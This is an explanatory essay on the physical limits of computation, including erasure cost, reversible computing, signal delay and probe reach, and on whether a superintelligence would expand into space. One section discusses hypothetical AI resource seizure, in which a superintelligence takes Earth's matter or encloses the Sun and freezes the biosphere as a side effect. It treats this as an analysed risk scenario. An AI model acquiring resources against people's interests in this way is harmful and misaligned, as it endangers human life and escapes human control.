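# The Physics of Optimal Computation and Whether a Superintelligence Would Expand into Space

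## What is being asked, and what must one know first?

Physics limits how much any machine can compute with a given supply of matter and energy. Those limits bear on what a superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would do with the resources around it in the distant future. Writers on the subject usually picture such a system as an optimizer, an agent that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, and they have described three broad options for it. It could expand, taking control of matter and energy over a growing volume of space. It could concentrate, staying in a small region and making better use of what is there. Or it could wait, storing its resources until the universe is colder and each step of a computation takes less energy.

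An agent might combine these. The philosopher Clément Vidal, in *Black Holes* (2011), pointed out that using more energy and using energy more efficiently are compatible trends. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a civilization that does most of its computing at efficient sites near home and still sends cheap probes to nearby stars. So the question is often how much of each an agent would do, and in particular whether anything would push it to take distant resources.

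### Four lines of argument

The oldest line of argument concerns the physical limits on computation: how fast a machine with a given amount of energy can run, how much it can store, and how little heat it can produce. Some of these limits favour small machines, because signals take time to cross a large one. Others allow more computation with more energy, more matter or colder surroundings.

The futurist John Smart took the case for smallness furthest in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), which proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations withdraw into ever denser and more efficient structures and end in something like a black hole. Smart treats this as a law of development, comparable to the growth of an embryo, and regards civilizations that stay in ordinary space as rare failures.

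Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, began instead from the fact that computing takes less energy as the surroundings get colder. They suggested that a civilization trying to compute as much as possible would aestivate, lying dormant until the universe cooled, as some animals sleep through a hot summer. It would still expand first, to secure its raw materials.

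The economics of expansion concerns the resources it requires and the benefits it brings. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take little energy compared with the output of a single star. It is less clear that the benefits justify even that much, since they arrive after millions or billions of years and distant colonies may never be able to share what they compute.

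### Energy, entropy and the cold sky

The total amount of energy never changes, but the ability to do work with it can run out. For example, a small heat engine placed between a cup of hot coffee and the cool air of a room could turn a fan as long as the coffee is hotter than the air. After a few hours, the coffee and the room reach the same temperature and the fan stops for good, even though all the energy is still there.

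Entropy increases as heat spreads from the cup into the room. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of atoms and energy would look the same from outside. There are vastly more of these when the heat has spread through the room than when it is concentrated in the cup. Negentropy is how far a system's entropy is below its maximum, and it determines how much work anyone can still extract. The hot cup and cool room have some negentropy until they reach the same temperature.

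A computer needs negentropy, as the fan does. To erase a bit, meaning to reset a memory cell to a standard state whatever it held before, the machine has to move entropy into its surroundings. The minimum heat this releases, called the Landauer limit, is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, so a joule can erase twice as many bits at half the temperature. Sandberg and colleagues note that a store of particles with aligned spins could be used instead of energy, although somebody would have to find such a store or do the work of making one.

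A machine can run on starlight because the star is hot and the space around it is cold. The astronomer Jason Wright notes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) that collectors around a star must radiate away all the energy they consume as waste heat, unless they send it off in a more orderly form such as radio waves. The temperature of the sky therefore matters in practice, because the waste heat goes there.

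Most of that sky glows faintly with the cosmic background radiation. For about its first 380,000 years the universe was hot, dense and opaque. Then it became transparent, and the light from that moment has been travelling ever since. *The expanding universe* (2017) describes this light as the current boundary of what anyone can observe. The expansion of space has stretched the light waves. Longer waves carry less energy, so the radiation has cooled to about 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero).

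The universe will keep cooling, because its temperature falls as distances grow. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives the standard forecast that cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. The temperature will then halve every 12 billion years, down to a floor a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero.

Location matters as well as time. Ćirković had already argued in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) that interstellar space gets colder with distance from the centre of the galaxy and approaches 2.7 kelvin only between galaxies. A machine can refrigerate itself below the temperature of its surroundings, but pumping out the heat takes work. The cooling method that takes the least work is contact with the coldest large thing available.

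### Swarms, probes and the part of the universe within reach

A Dyson swarm is a large set of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed it in 1960, and Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020) records that he had in mind a loose collection of objects on independent orbits. Popular accounts soon turned it into a solid shell, which Dyson immediately told his critics was "mechanically impossible". Armstrong and Sandberg sketch a light version in which thin mirrors focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. A swarm could capture far more sunlight than the Earth, which intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

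A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Nobody has built one. The sender would only need to launch a small seed, because asteroids at the destination would provide the rest of the material. Armstrong and Sandberg compare the seed to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a very large factory for making more acorns. If each probe sends out several more after it arrives, their numbers grow so quickly that most of the time needed to fill a galaxy is travel time.

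No probe, however fast, can reach a galaxy beyond a certain distance. The space between galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating, so even light that leaves today for a remote enough galaxy will never arrive. Ord puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years, in present-day distances. We can in principle see regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, because their light set out when everything was much closer together. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, and (16.5/46.4)³ is about 0.045, so less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe can still be influenced from here. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit.

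The reachable universe, the region that a probe launched now could ever reach, is even smaller because probes travel slower than light. Armstrong and Sandberg's limits, converted from parsecs, are roughly 4 billion light years for a probe launched at half the speed of light and 13 billion for one launched at 99%. They estimate that about 116 million bright galaxies lie within the smaller distance and 4.1 billion within the larger.

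The region also shrinks the longer one waits. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group together despite the expansion of the universe, but Ord calculates that in around 150 billion years everything outside the group will be out of reach. All these figures assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as in the standard model. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and the figures would have to be recalculated for a universe without acceleration.

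### Why so much of this is about aliens

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrial civilizations. The question has force because they have had ample time to reach us. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in a million years, and could have done so 4,500 times since the Earth formed. A single civilization with self-replicating probes would be enough to spread across the galaxy. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from the absence of visitors that humans are alone. Vidal and colleagues argue that this reasoning is flawed because people have barely begun to look for probes or their traces.

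Anyone who thinks advanced civilizations exist must explain why those able to expand have not done so, or have done so without leaving a trace. The physics of computation is a good place to look for an explanation. A civilization might be too small to see, gone from ordinary space, or dormant. This is why speculation about optimal computers has appeared largely in astronautics and astrobiology journals, under titles about extraterrestrials.

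These ideas come from the debate over the Fermi paradox, which matters when applying them to a machine built on Earth. An explanation of the empty sky has to hold for practically every civilization, because a single exception could fill the sky with traces, whereas a forecast about one superintelligence has to hold only for that one. An idea can therefore fail as an answer to the Fermi paradox and still correctly describe what a particular agent would do. For example, Sandberg and colleagues allow that some civilizations might never expand and instead wait at home. They set this possibility aside because impatient neighbours would still be visible, which is a good reason when explaining the empty sky but has no bearing on whether a particular AI would stay home.

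### Taking the Earth and taking the stars

Much writing on AI risk assumes that a powerful optimizer would gain control of ever more matter, energy and computing power as a means to its goal. Such resource acquisition would be an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for this claim in 2012, and Sandberg and colleagues rely on the claim when they assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources". In the local version of the claim, a superintelligence takes what is on and near the Earth, while in the cosmic version it takes whatever it can reach.

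An agent could fit the local version only. Suppose a system has to finish an enormous calculation within ten years. It can use the Earth's power stations, its metals and the sunlight nearby, but not a star ten light years away, which could not send back a result in under twenty years. Or suppose that what the agent values depends on contact between all its parts. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, such an agent gains little by expanding far beyond its own supercluster of galaxies, because the expansion of space will eventually cut the parts off from one another.

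Waiting can have a similar effect. By their estimate, the mass of the Earth alone, converted to energy in the very cold future, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. An agent that wants a large but finite amount of computation might be content with that, though the Earth's inhabitants would still lose their planet.

The opposite case is an agent that spreads through the galaxy and leaves the Earth alone. People sometimes find this plausible, and reassuring, because space is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, disputes this reasoning in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm wide enough to keep the Earth lit would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. That is the same proportion as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune,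 and Arnault does not give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. The argument is sound but limited, since an agent with even a faint interest in keeping the Earth alive could do so by giving up almost nothing. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether the agent has that interest, as Yudkowsky says himself, and very little on the size of the solar system.

The versions of the question are distinct, but the answer to one can affect the answer to another. *But why would the AI kill us?* responds to the suggestion that a superintelligence might leave people alone and mine asteroids instead. It argues that the biosphere would still freeze once the system had enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere. In that scenario, the Earth is lost as a side effect of a project with another purpose.

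### Computing the most, and wanting something else

Physics lets us rank the ways of using a given stock of matter and energy by how much computation each yields, but even this ranking depends on whether we measure total operations or the time taken to reach an answer. An agent that wants the most operations in total has reason to run slowly and to wait until each unit of energy allows the most operations, while one that needs an answer soon has reason to pack its hardware close together.

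The kind of calculation matters too. Sandberg and colleagues consider a machine the size of a supercluster, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. If the purpose is to produce happiness in many separate places, the delay hardly matters, because each place can work independently. But if every step needs data from every part of the machine, it spends nearly all its time waiting for messages to arrive.

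We cannot learn from thermodynamics whether an agent would want computation in the first place. Sandberg and colleagues use information processing as a measure of how much an agent could achieve, because they think nearly any goal requires some, but they do not claim that anyone would value it for itself. They also acknowledge that if energy could be turned directly into something valuable without computing, there would be no reward for waiting until the universe cools. Sandberg made the broader point in an interview with 80,000 Hours that one can map the limits of what is physically possible, but nobody knows what goals future people will have.

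Whether a superintelligence would expand into space depends heavily on its goals, as a recent disagreement shows. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations guided by rational AI would lose interest in spreading through the galaxy, insofar as their motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about those motives but rejects the conclusion, and neither needs to dispute the other's physics. Ivliev writes that "rationality is goal-relative", and argues that an agent concerned with its own survival, or with preserving knowledge, would want backups around other stars, which would take few resources.

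The economist Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), goes further. He argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself fully satisfied with what it has and would then have no use for infinite energy or land. This is possible, but an agent would presumably judge such a change by the goals it already has. An agent that wants to compute as much as possible would therefore have an obvious reason not to make itself content with less.

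## What limits does physics set on computation?

Physicists have worked out separate limits on a computer's heat, speed and storage. The kind of computer an agent built would determine which limit it reached first.

### The price of erasing a bit

The Landauer limit on the heat from erasing a bit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, according to which total entropy never decreases. The entropy of an object is k ln W, where W is the number of states it might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Once a machine has reset the cell to 0, only one state is possible and the cell's entropy is zero, so the entropy of something else must have risen by at least k ln 2.

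Usually that something is a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that absorbing heat does not change their temperature. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, give the remaining steps. By the definition of temperature, raising the entropy of a bath at temperature T by ΔS takes an amount of heat TΔS. Erasing N random bits therefore releases at least

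Q = N k T ln 2

of heat, and since energy does not come from nowhere, some source has to provide the same amount as work. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the sky between the galaxies, it is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

We get the same answer from a simple memory cell in which a single molecule in a box represents a bit, with the left half standing for 0 and the right half for 1. Removing the wall between the halves and slowly pushing a piston in from the right to the middle erases the bit, because the molecule ends up on the left wherever it started. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so the total work needed to halve the volume is kT ln 2. The physicist Charles Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, draws the same comparison between erasing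 random data and slowly compressing a gas.

The T in the formula is the temperature where the heat finally goes, so refrigerating the computer does not lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at a low temperature T₁ releases only kT₁ ln 2, but an ideal refrigerator needs a further kT₁ ln 2 × (T₂/T₁ − 1) of work to move that heat into surroundings at T₂, for a total of kT₂ ln 2. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) raises this problem for hardware that runs at 0.015 kelvin. In a room at 300 kelvin, even an ideal refrigerator would use about 20,000 joules of work for each joule of heat it removed from such hardware.

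An agent can also get rid of entropy without releasing heat if it controls a reservoir, a bounded store of negentropy such as a battery or a star. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel point out that one bit of negentropy in the reservoir can erase one bit of memory, whatever the temperature outside. This point is the basis of their disagreement with Sandberg and colleagues over whether an agent gains by waiting for a colder universe.

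Some critics reject Landauer's principle or think it adds nothing. John Earman and John Norton objected that it is not independent of the second law, and Bennett largely agrees, calling it in a sense a restatement of that law. This weakens any defense of the second law that relies on the principle, but it also makes the principle's limit on computers as secure as the second law itself.

Orly Shenker objected that a computer following a fixed program from a known starting point passes through a single chain of states, so no step actually merges two possibilities into one, and perhaps none has to release heat. Bennett replies that a mechanism built to merge two possibilities wastes the energy anyway. In the box, removing the wall lets the molecule expand into twice the space without doing any work, and the piston then has to do work to push it back. But he accepts that the chain has no branches,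 and concludes that the program can always be rewritten without merging steps.

### How to compute without erasing

Ordinary programs erase information all the time. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of a computer that replaces 2 and 2 with their sum. The resulting 4 could also have come from 1 and 3, so the original numbers can't be recovered from it. Rolf Landauer of IBM, who discovered the limit in 1961, considered a machine that would record everything it did. He gave up the idea because the record would soon fill the memory, and clearing it would use as much energy as the machine had saved.

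In *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Bennett (1973) showed how a machine can clear its record of intermediate results without having to dissipate energy. The machine first runs the computation forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the computation backwards, which removes the intermediate results in reverse order.

Suppose the task is to add 2 and 2 and square the sum. The machine writes 4 into one blank cell and 16 into another, then copies the 16 into a third cell for the answer. Working backwards, it squares the 4 again and subtracts the result from the second cell, which leaves 0. It then adds 2 and 2 again and subtracts the sum from the first cell, which also leaves 0. The memory now holds 2, 2 and the answer 16, and the first two cells are blank for reuse.

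Resetting a cell in this way differs from erasing it, which leaves no way to tell what the cell held. The machine subtracts a number known to equal the cell's contents, so adding the number back would restore them. In his lecture slides, Bennett compares the method to laying a row of stepping stones across a river and then picking them up.

The method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation. It also needs a lot of temporary storage, because the record grows with every step. Bennett showed how to reduce this storage by dividing a long job into segments and clearing the record after each. For a job of n steps that uses s cells of memory, this cuts temporary storage from about n cells to about 2√(ns), but doubles the time again. A job with a trillion steps and a million cells of memory would need about two billion cells of temporary storage instead of a trillion.

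The original input remains at the end, because without it the machine could not always retrace its steps. Keeping it is rarely a serious burden, since a short input can start a very long computation. When the input can be calculated from the answer, a longer version of the procedure removes the input as well.

### What still costs something

A reversible computer needs blank memory for the answers it keeps. Blank memory is valuable because making a cell blank requires moving entropy elsewhere. Bennett (1982) treats a tape full of zeros as the converse of erasure for this reason, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that producing N zeroed bits takes at least NkT ln 2 of energy. The energy needed depends on how much the agent wants to remember and hardly at all on how long it computes. For example, a calculation with 10²⁰ steps and a yes-or-no answer uses up one blank bit.

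Errors are harder to avoid because heat, vibration and stray radiation disturb any real machine, and the disturbance spreads through later steps until the results are worthless. Gidney (2017), in *Reversible Computation isn't Free*, notes that removing this noise is the same as clearing bits, so the Landauer limit applies to it. But the energy this takes is proportional to the noise that leaks in rather than to the number of operations. Gidney adds that getting data in and results out also takes energy, though a negligible amount for a long computation, and that refrigerators and control electronics may use more than the computer itself.

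Better construction reduces the number of errors. A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1, and the chance that random heat carries it over a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). Doubling the barrier squares this factor, from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at 40 kT to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ at 80 kT. Bits can also pass through the barrier by quantum tunnelling, which is rarer in larger and heavier cells. Higher barriers and larger, heavier cells still don't reduce the error rate to zero. Sandberg and colleagues cite Freeman Dyson's calculation that over 10⁶⁵ years even solid matter flows like a liquid, so a memory that had to last that long would need repairs. The minimum energy that error correction would need in a large machine is still unclear, and in his 2011 notes Bennett described the subject as in its infancy.

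The remaining source of energy loss is friction. Bennett's 1973 paper describes a computer whose parts move about at random, as molecules do, and which can step backwards as easily as forwards. Without a push, it would wander back and forth and take about n² moves to finish a calculation of n steps. If each forward step releases a small amount of energy ε, less than kT, the machine drifts forwards at a speed proportional to ε/kT. Halving the energy per step therefore halves the speed, and the energy can be made as small as desired if the computer runs slowly enough.

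Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a frictionless computer on paper, in which perfectly elastic billiard balls compute by bouncing off one another. Bennett found that the slightest outside influence would ruin it. Even the gravity of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a hundred or so collisions. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) proves that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must produce entropy, and that the minimum per operation is proportional to the speed.

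Running a computer more slowly reduces friction but gives errors more time to accumulate. Bennett and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, but it can also be written as a simple formula. If each operation takes a time τ, friction produces entropy a/τ and errors produce bτ, where a and b depend on the hardware. The total reaches its minimum, 2√(ab), when τ = √(a/b). Reducing the error rate to a hundredth therefore makes the optimal operation time ten times longer and the entropy per operation ten times smaller. A finite store of negentropy allows only a finite number of operations, but that number could be very large in a well-built machine.

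### Speed, storage and a one-kilogram computer

If energy is plentiful, the limit on how fast a computer can run comes from quantum mechanics instead. A system can change observably only if it is in a combination of states with different energies, which oscillate at different frequencies. In the simplest case, such as flipping a single bit, the system becomes fully distinguishable from how it started once two of these states are half a cycle out of step. This happens sooner if their energies are further apart.

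Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least a time of πħ/2E to reach a distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. This total is the same whether the energy is in one very fast component or spread across a billion slow ones.

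A region's energy and size together limit how much information it can store. Fitting more distinguishable states into a small region takes finer detail, and in quantum mechanics finer detail means shorter wavelengths and more energy. Jacob Bekenstein derived that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that only black holes reach this limit.

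In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd applied these results to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy E is mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most 2E/πħ, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second. The Bekenstein limit for a kilogram within a radius of 5 centimetres is about 10⁴² bits, but Lloyd estimated the computer's memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits by calculating how many states the energy would have if it filled the litre as radiation.

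All the matter in this machine would have turned into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He does not claim that anyone could control such a machine. His estimate for matter that stays as atoms is probably a better guide to what an advanced engineer could hope for. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the forces between nuclei and electrons changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

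### One kilogram against the whole Sun

If an agent could turn the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts into work, the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin would allow it about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. This is about 4,000 times less than the number of operations per second that one kilogram of matter allows in principle.

| Quantity | Number per second |
|---|---|
| Erasures from the Sun's whole output, at 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
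| Erasures from the Sun's whole output, at 2.7 K | 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Operations in one kilogram, all of it converted to energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Operations in one kilogram of ordinary matter | about 10⁴⁰ |

The figures are consistent because an operation need not be an erasure. In the Margolus-Levitin limit, an operation is a change from one state to another, and a reversible change need not release any heat. That limit concerns the energy a machine contains, while Landauer's limit concerns the energy that leaves it as heat. A pendulum similarly needs energy to swing, but it gets that energy back on each swing and needs new energy only to replace what it loses to friction.

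If Lloyd's computer erased a bit at every operation, it would need 1.6 × 10³⁰ watts at 300 kelvin, the output of about 4,100 Suns. Lloyd calculated that even if it erased bits only to correct errors, and made one error in every ten billion operations, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. These rare errors would require so much power because the computer would erase them at its own temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin, where erasing a bit takes about two million times as much energy as at room temperature. Lloyd concluded that it would be better to run the computer more slowly.

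Which resource an agent would run short of therefore depends on how reversible its computing is. If every step erases a bit, the scarce resource is negentropy, and extra matter is of little use, because one kilogram of ordinary matter working at Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations per second would need about 160 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the machine hardly ever erases anything, power is no longer the constraint. Memory and speed then depend on the amount of matter, and total computation depends on how long the machine can keep running.

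Real machines would be somewhere in between, and Earley shows how the resources trade off for them. A machine's maximum computing rate is proportional to the square root of the product of its mass-energy and the rate at which it can get rid of entropy. If the rate of entropy removal stays the same, four times as much hardware can do twice as much computing. Alternatively, twice as many processors running at half the speed do the same work and produce half the entropy. An agent willing to compute slowly can therefore partly replace energy with matter.

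### How far today's machines are from the limits

Present computers are far from these limits. In its 2026 specifications for the Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 processors that performs 2 × 10²¹ four-bit operations per second. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or about 17 million times the Landauer limit for one bit at 300 kelvin.

The comparison is a little unfair because each operation erases many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even an ideal conventional chip would need to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for one four-bit operation. Counting each switch as one erasure reduces the gap to a factor of 6,000 to 600,000. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* gives a typical figure of 100,000 for logic gates, which is within this range.

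Computers use much of their energy to move data. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, switching a gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, sending one bit across a chip takes 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and fetching a bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. Each signal must charge a length of wire, and wires have not improved the way transistors have.

Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary chips could reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a wide margin of uncertainty. That is about 235 times the efficiency of the Rubin site. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware has been getting roughly 40% more efficient each year, and at that pace it would reach the ceiling in about 16 years. Each operation at the ceiling would still use 74,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. Going much further would require chips that recover their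 energy, and the estimate doesn't cover those.

Engineers at MIT built prototypes of such chips in the 1990s. The most advanced effort now is at Vaire Computing, a London company that Hannah Earley co-founded and where Michael Frank, one of the MIT group, works. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a circuit that raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers part of the energy on each cycle. An ordinary chip changes the voltage abruptly and loses all of that energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

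Ice River is still a very simple device. Earley said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that the team had put most of its effort into the power circuit and kept the logic to shift registers and adders. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the adder, which agrees with the 30% saving, and 1.77 for an array of capacitors. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" than anyone before it to a useful reversible chip. The engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava warned that the method is slow and that using more chips to compensate raises the cost. Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

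A 30% saving is tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap, and we can infer little from it about how far the technique can go. Running existing circuits more slowly is not a general solution, because many leak current even when idle. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) finds that the relation between speed and wasted energy depends on the circuit. DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, wastes the least energy when it runs very slowly, but this is not true of every design.

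Living cells are better evidence that machines could come close to the limit. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA performs a logically reversible operation, and Bennett estimated in 1973 that the genetic machinery as a whole uses roughly 5 to 50 kT per step. That is between 7 and 70 times the Landauer limit for one bit. He thought cells could use even less if they worked more slowly, but they presumably need speed to keep ahead of radiation damage and competing organisms.

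### Would reversible computing make energy unnecessary?

Even a superintelligence that avoided nearly all erasure might have reason to expand and collect the energy of many stars. Sandberg and colleagues consider the objection that "it would seem unnecessary to gather energy resources" for a civilization that did all its computing reversibly. They reject it because such a civilization would still need fresh memory and error correction. Its resource use could be very low but never zero, so it would eventually use up any finite store.

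That answer is correct, but it does not settle how much energy an agent would want. If an agent needs only 10⁵⁰ operations and erases one bit per operation at 300 kelvin, it needs 2.9 × 10²⁹ joules, about as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in 52,000 years. It would then have good reason to build solar collectors in space. If it instead erases one bit per million operations and runs slowly enough for friction to be negligible, 19 days of that sunlight would be enough. Reversible computing could therefore remove the need for an agent with a limited goal to leave the planet.

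An agent that wants as much computing as possible still has reason to expand, because reversible computing lets it do a million times more with the energy of each new star, just as with its own. It would also want more matter, both to store results and to spread the work over more and slower processors. By Earley's formula, doubling both its hardware and its capacity to get rid of entropy can double its rate of computing, while doubling only its hardware can raise the rate by about 41%.

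## Does efficient computing favour staying compact?

Adding hardware to compute faster also makes a computer larger, and its signals cannot travel faster than light. A fast mind spread over a large region would spend much of its time waiting for signals to cross it, and several writers conclude from this that advanced intelligence will stay small. However, the need to remove heat favours a larger computer, because heat leaves through the surface.

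### Delay measured in thoughts

The faster a mind thinks, the more a communication delay matters. Jacob Cannell made this argument around 2011 in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A neuron can fire in about a millisecond. A messenger once took months to cross a continent, over a billion times as long, while a message today crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, a few hundred times as long. Cannell argues that languages and cultures drift apart when delays are long relative to the speed of thought, because each group has new ideas faster than it can share them.

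Electronic minds would raise the ratio again. A mind running a million times faster than a human would experience a year about every 30 seconds. Light would cover only 300 metres in each of its subjective seconds, so it would seem to move about as fast as a jet. At a billion times human speed, light would cover 30 centimetres (Cannell mistakenly gives 300 centimetres). Cannell concludes that the core of such a mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer case.

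We can check this against the brain. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg suggests comparing the delay across a system with the time of one local processing step. Signals take up to 100 milliseconds to cross the brain and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the longest delays last around ten steps. The table shows how fast a mind of each size could think if it kept the brain's ratio of delay to step time and its signals travelled at light speed. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

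| Size of the mind | Time for light to cross it | Time to think one human second's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 centimetres | 0.1 nanoseconds | 1 nanosecond |
| 30 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| The Earth | 42 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
| A sphere of radius 1.7 AU | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| A sphere of radius 172 AU | 48 hours | 20 days |
| The supercluster in Sandberg and colleagues' example | 326 million years | 3.3 billion years |

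By this measure, even the desktop case is about ten times too wide for a mind running a billion times faster than ours. A mind as large as the Earth could think a little over twice as fast as a person. These figures are based on the most distant parts exchanging messages about ten times in each second's worth of thought, as they can in a brain. A mind whose distant parts communicated less often could be larger.

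Cannell concluded more broadly that complexity naturally expands "inwards, not outwards", and that civilizations would lose interest in space. Readers of the post objected that a mind can always slow itself down for a long journey, and that if delay split the Earth into billions of isolated cultures, at least one would probably leave. Cannell replied that the real obstacle was economic: better chips could double a population of AIs every few years, whereas a starship would need centuries to do the same. This is a good reason to improve the chips first, but not to stay home once they approach their physical limits, because more computing then requires more matter or energy.

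A patient agent might not mind the delay. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization the size of a supercluster could take about 10²⁵ steps in 10³⁴ years, even if it had to wait for a message to cross it before every step. They treat 10³⁴ years as a possible deadline because protons might have decayed by then. Delay is mainly a problem for an agent that needs its answer by a certain time, or whose memory deteriorates while it waits.

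### One shared state, or many separate jobs

A goal is serial if every step needs a single up-to-date state shared by the whole machine. Forecasting the weather a century ahead is largely serial, because each day's weather depends on the weather everywhere the day before. A goal is parallel if local units can work towards it on their own. Testing a trillion molecules to find a drug is parallel, because each processor can test its share and report only the promising ones.

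Compact and spread-out computers with the same energy can do the same number of operations per second, but Lloyd notes that compact ones are better for serial work and spread-out ones for parallel work. Even his one-litre computer would be suited mostly to parallel work, because each of its bits could change about nine billion times while a signal crossed the litre. The time a bit takes to change and the time a signal takes to cross the computer would become roughly equal only if the computer shrank into a black hole, the densest computer possible.

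Parallel computing also has limits when the answer is needed soon and in one place. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) describes an argument that Fisher published in 1988. Suppose a signal can travel one unit of distance per time step. After t time steps, only processors within t units can have affected the answer, so at most about t³ processors can have contributed. Each has performed at most t operations, for a total of at most about t⁴. A calculation with 10²⁴ operations therefore takes at least about a million time steps, however many processors are available. If it finishes in that time, processors more than about a million units away cannot contribute.

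Most large tasks are partly serial and partly parallel, and the crucial factor is how often the parts have to compare results. Consider a machine that periodically stops working until every part has received results from every other part. If the machine were 3.4 AU across and stopped after each day of work, it would be idle for 2% of the time. If it stopped after each second of work, it would be idle for more than 99.9% of the time. A machine 344 AU across that stopped after each day of work would be idle for two thirds of the time.

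At a workshop at MIT in June 2025, about 25 researchers considered minds that might draw power from the hot gas around the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages would take about ten minutes in a swarm around a star like the Sun, but days to years around one of these black holes. The participants thought this delay might matter more than power in determining whether such a system was one mind or a loose federation. They recommended a method they called "map locally, reduce rarely", in which each region does as much work as it can alone and the whole system seldom synchronizes.

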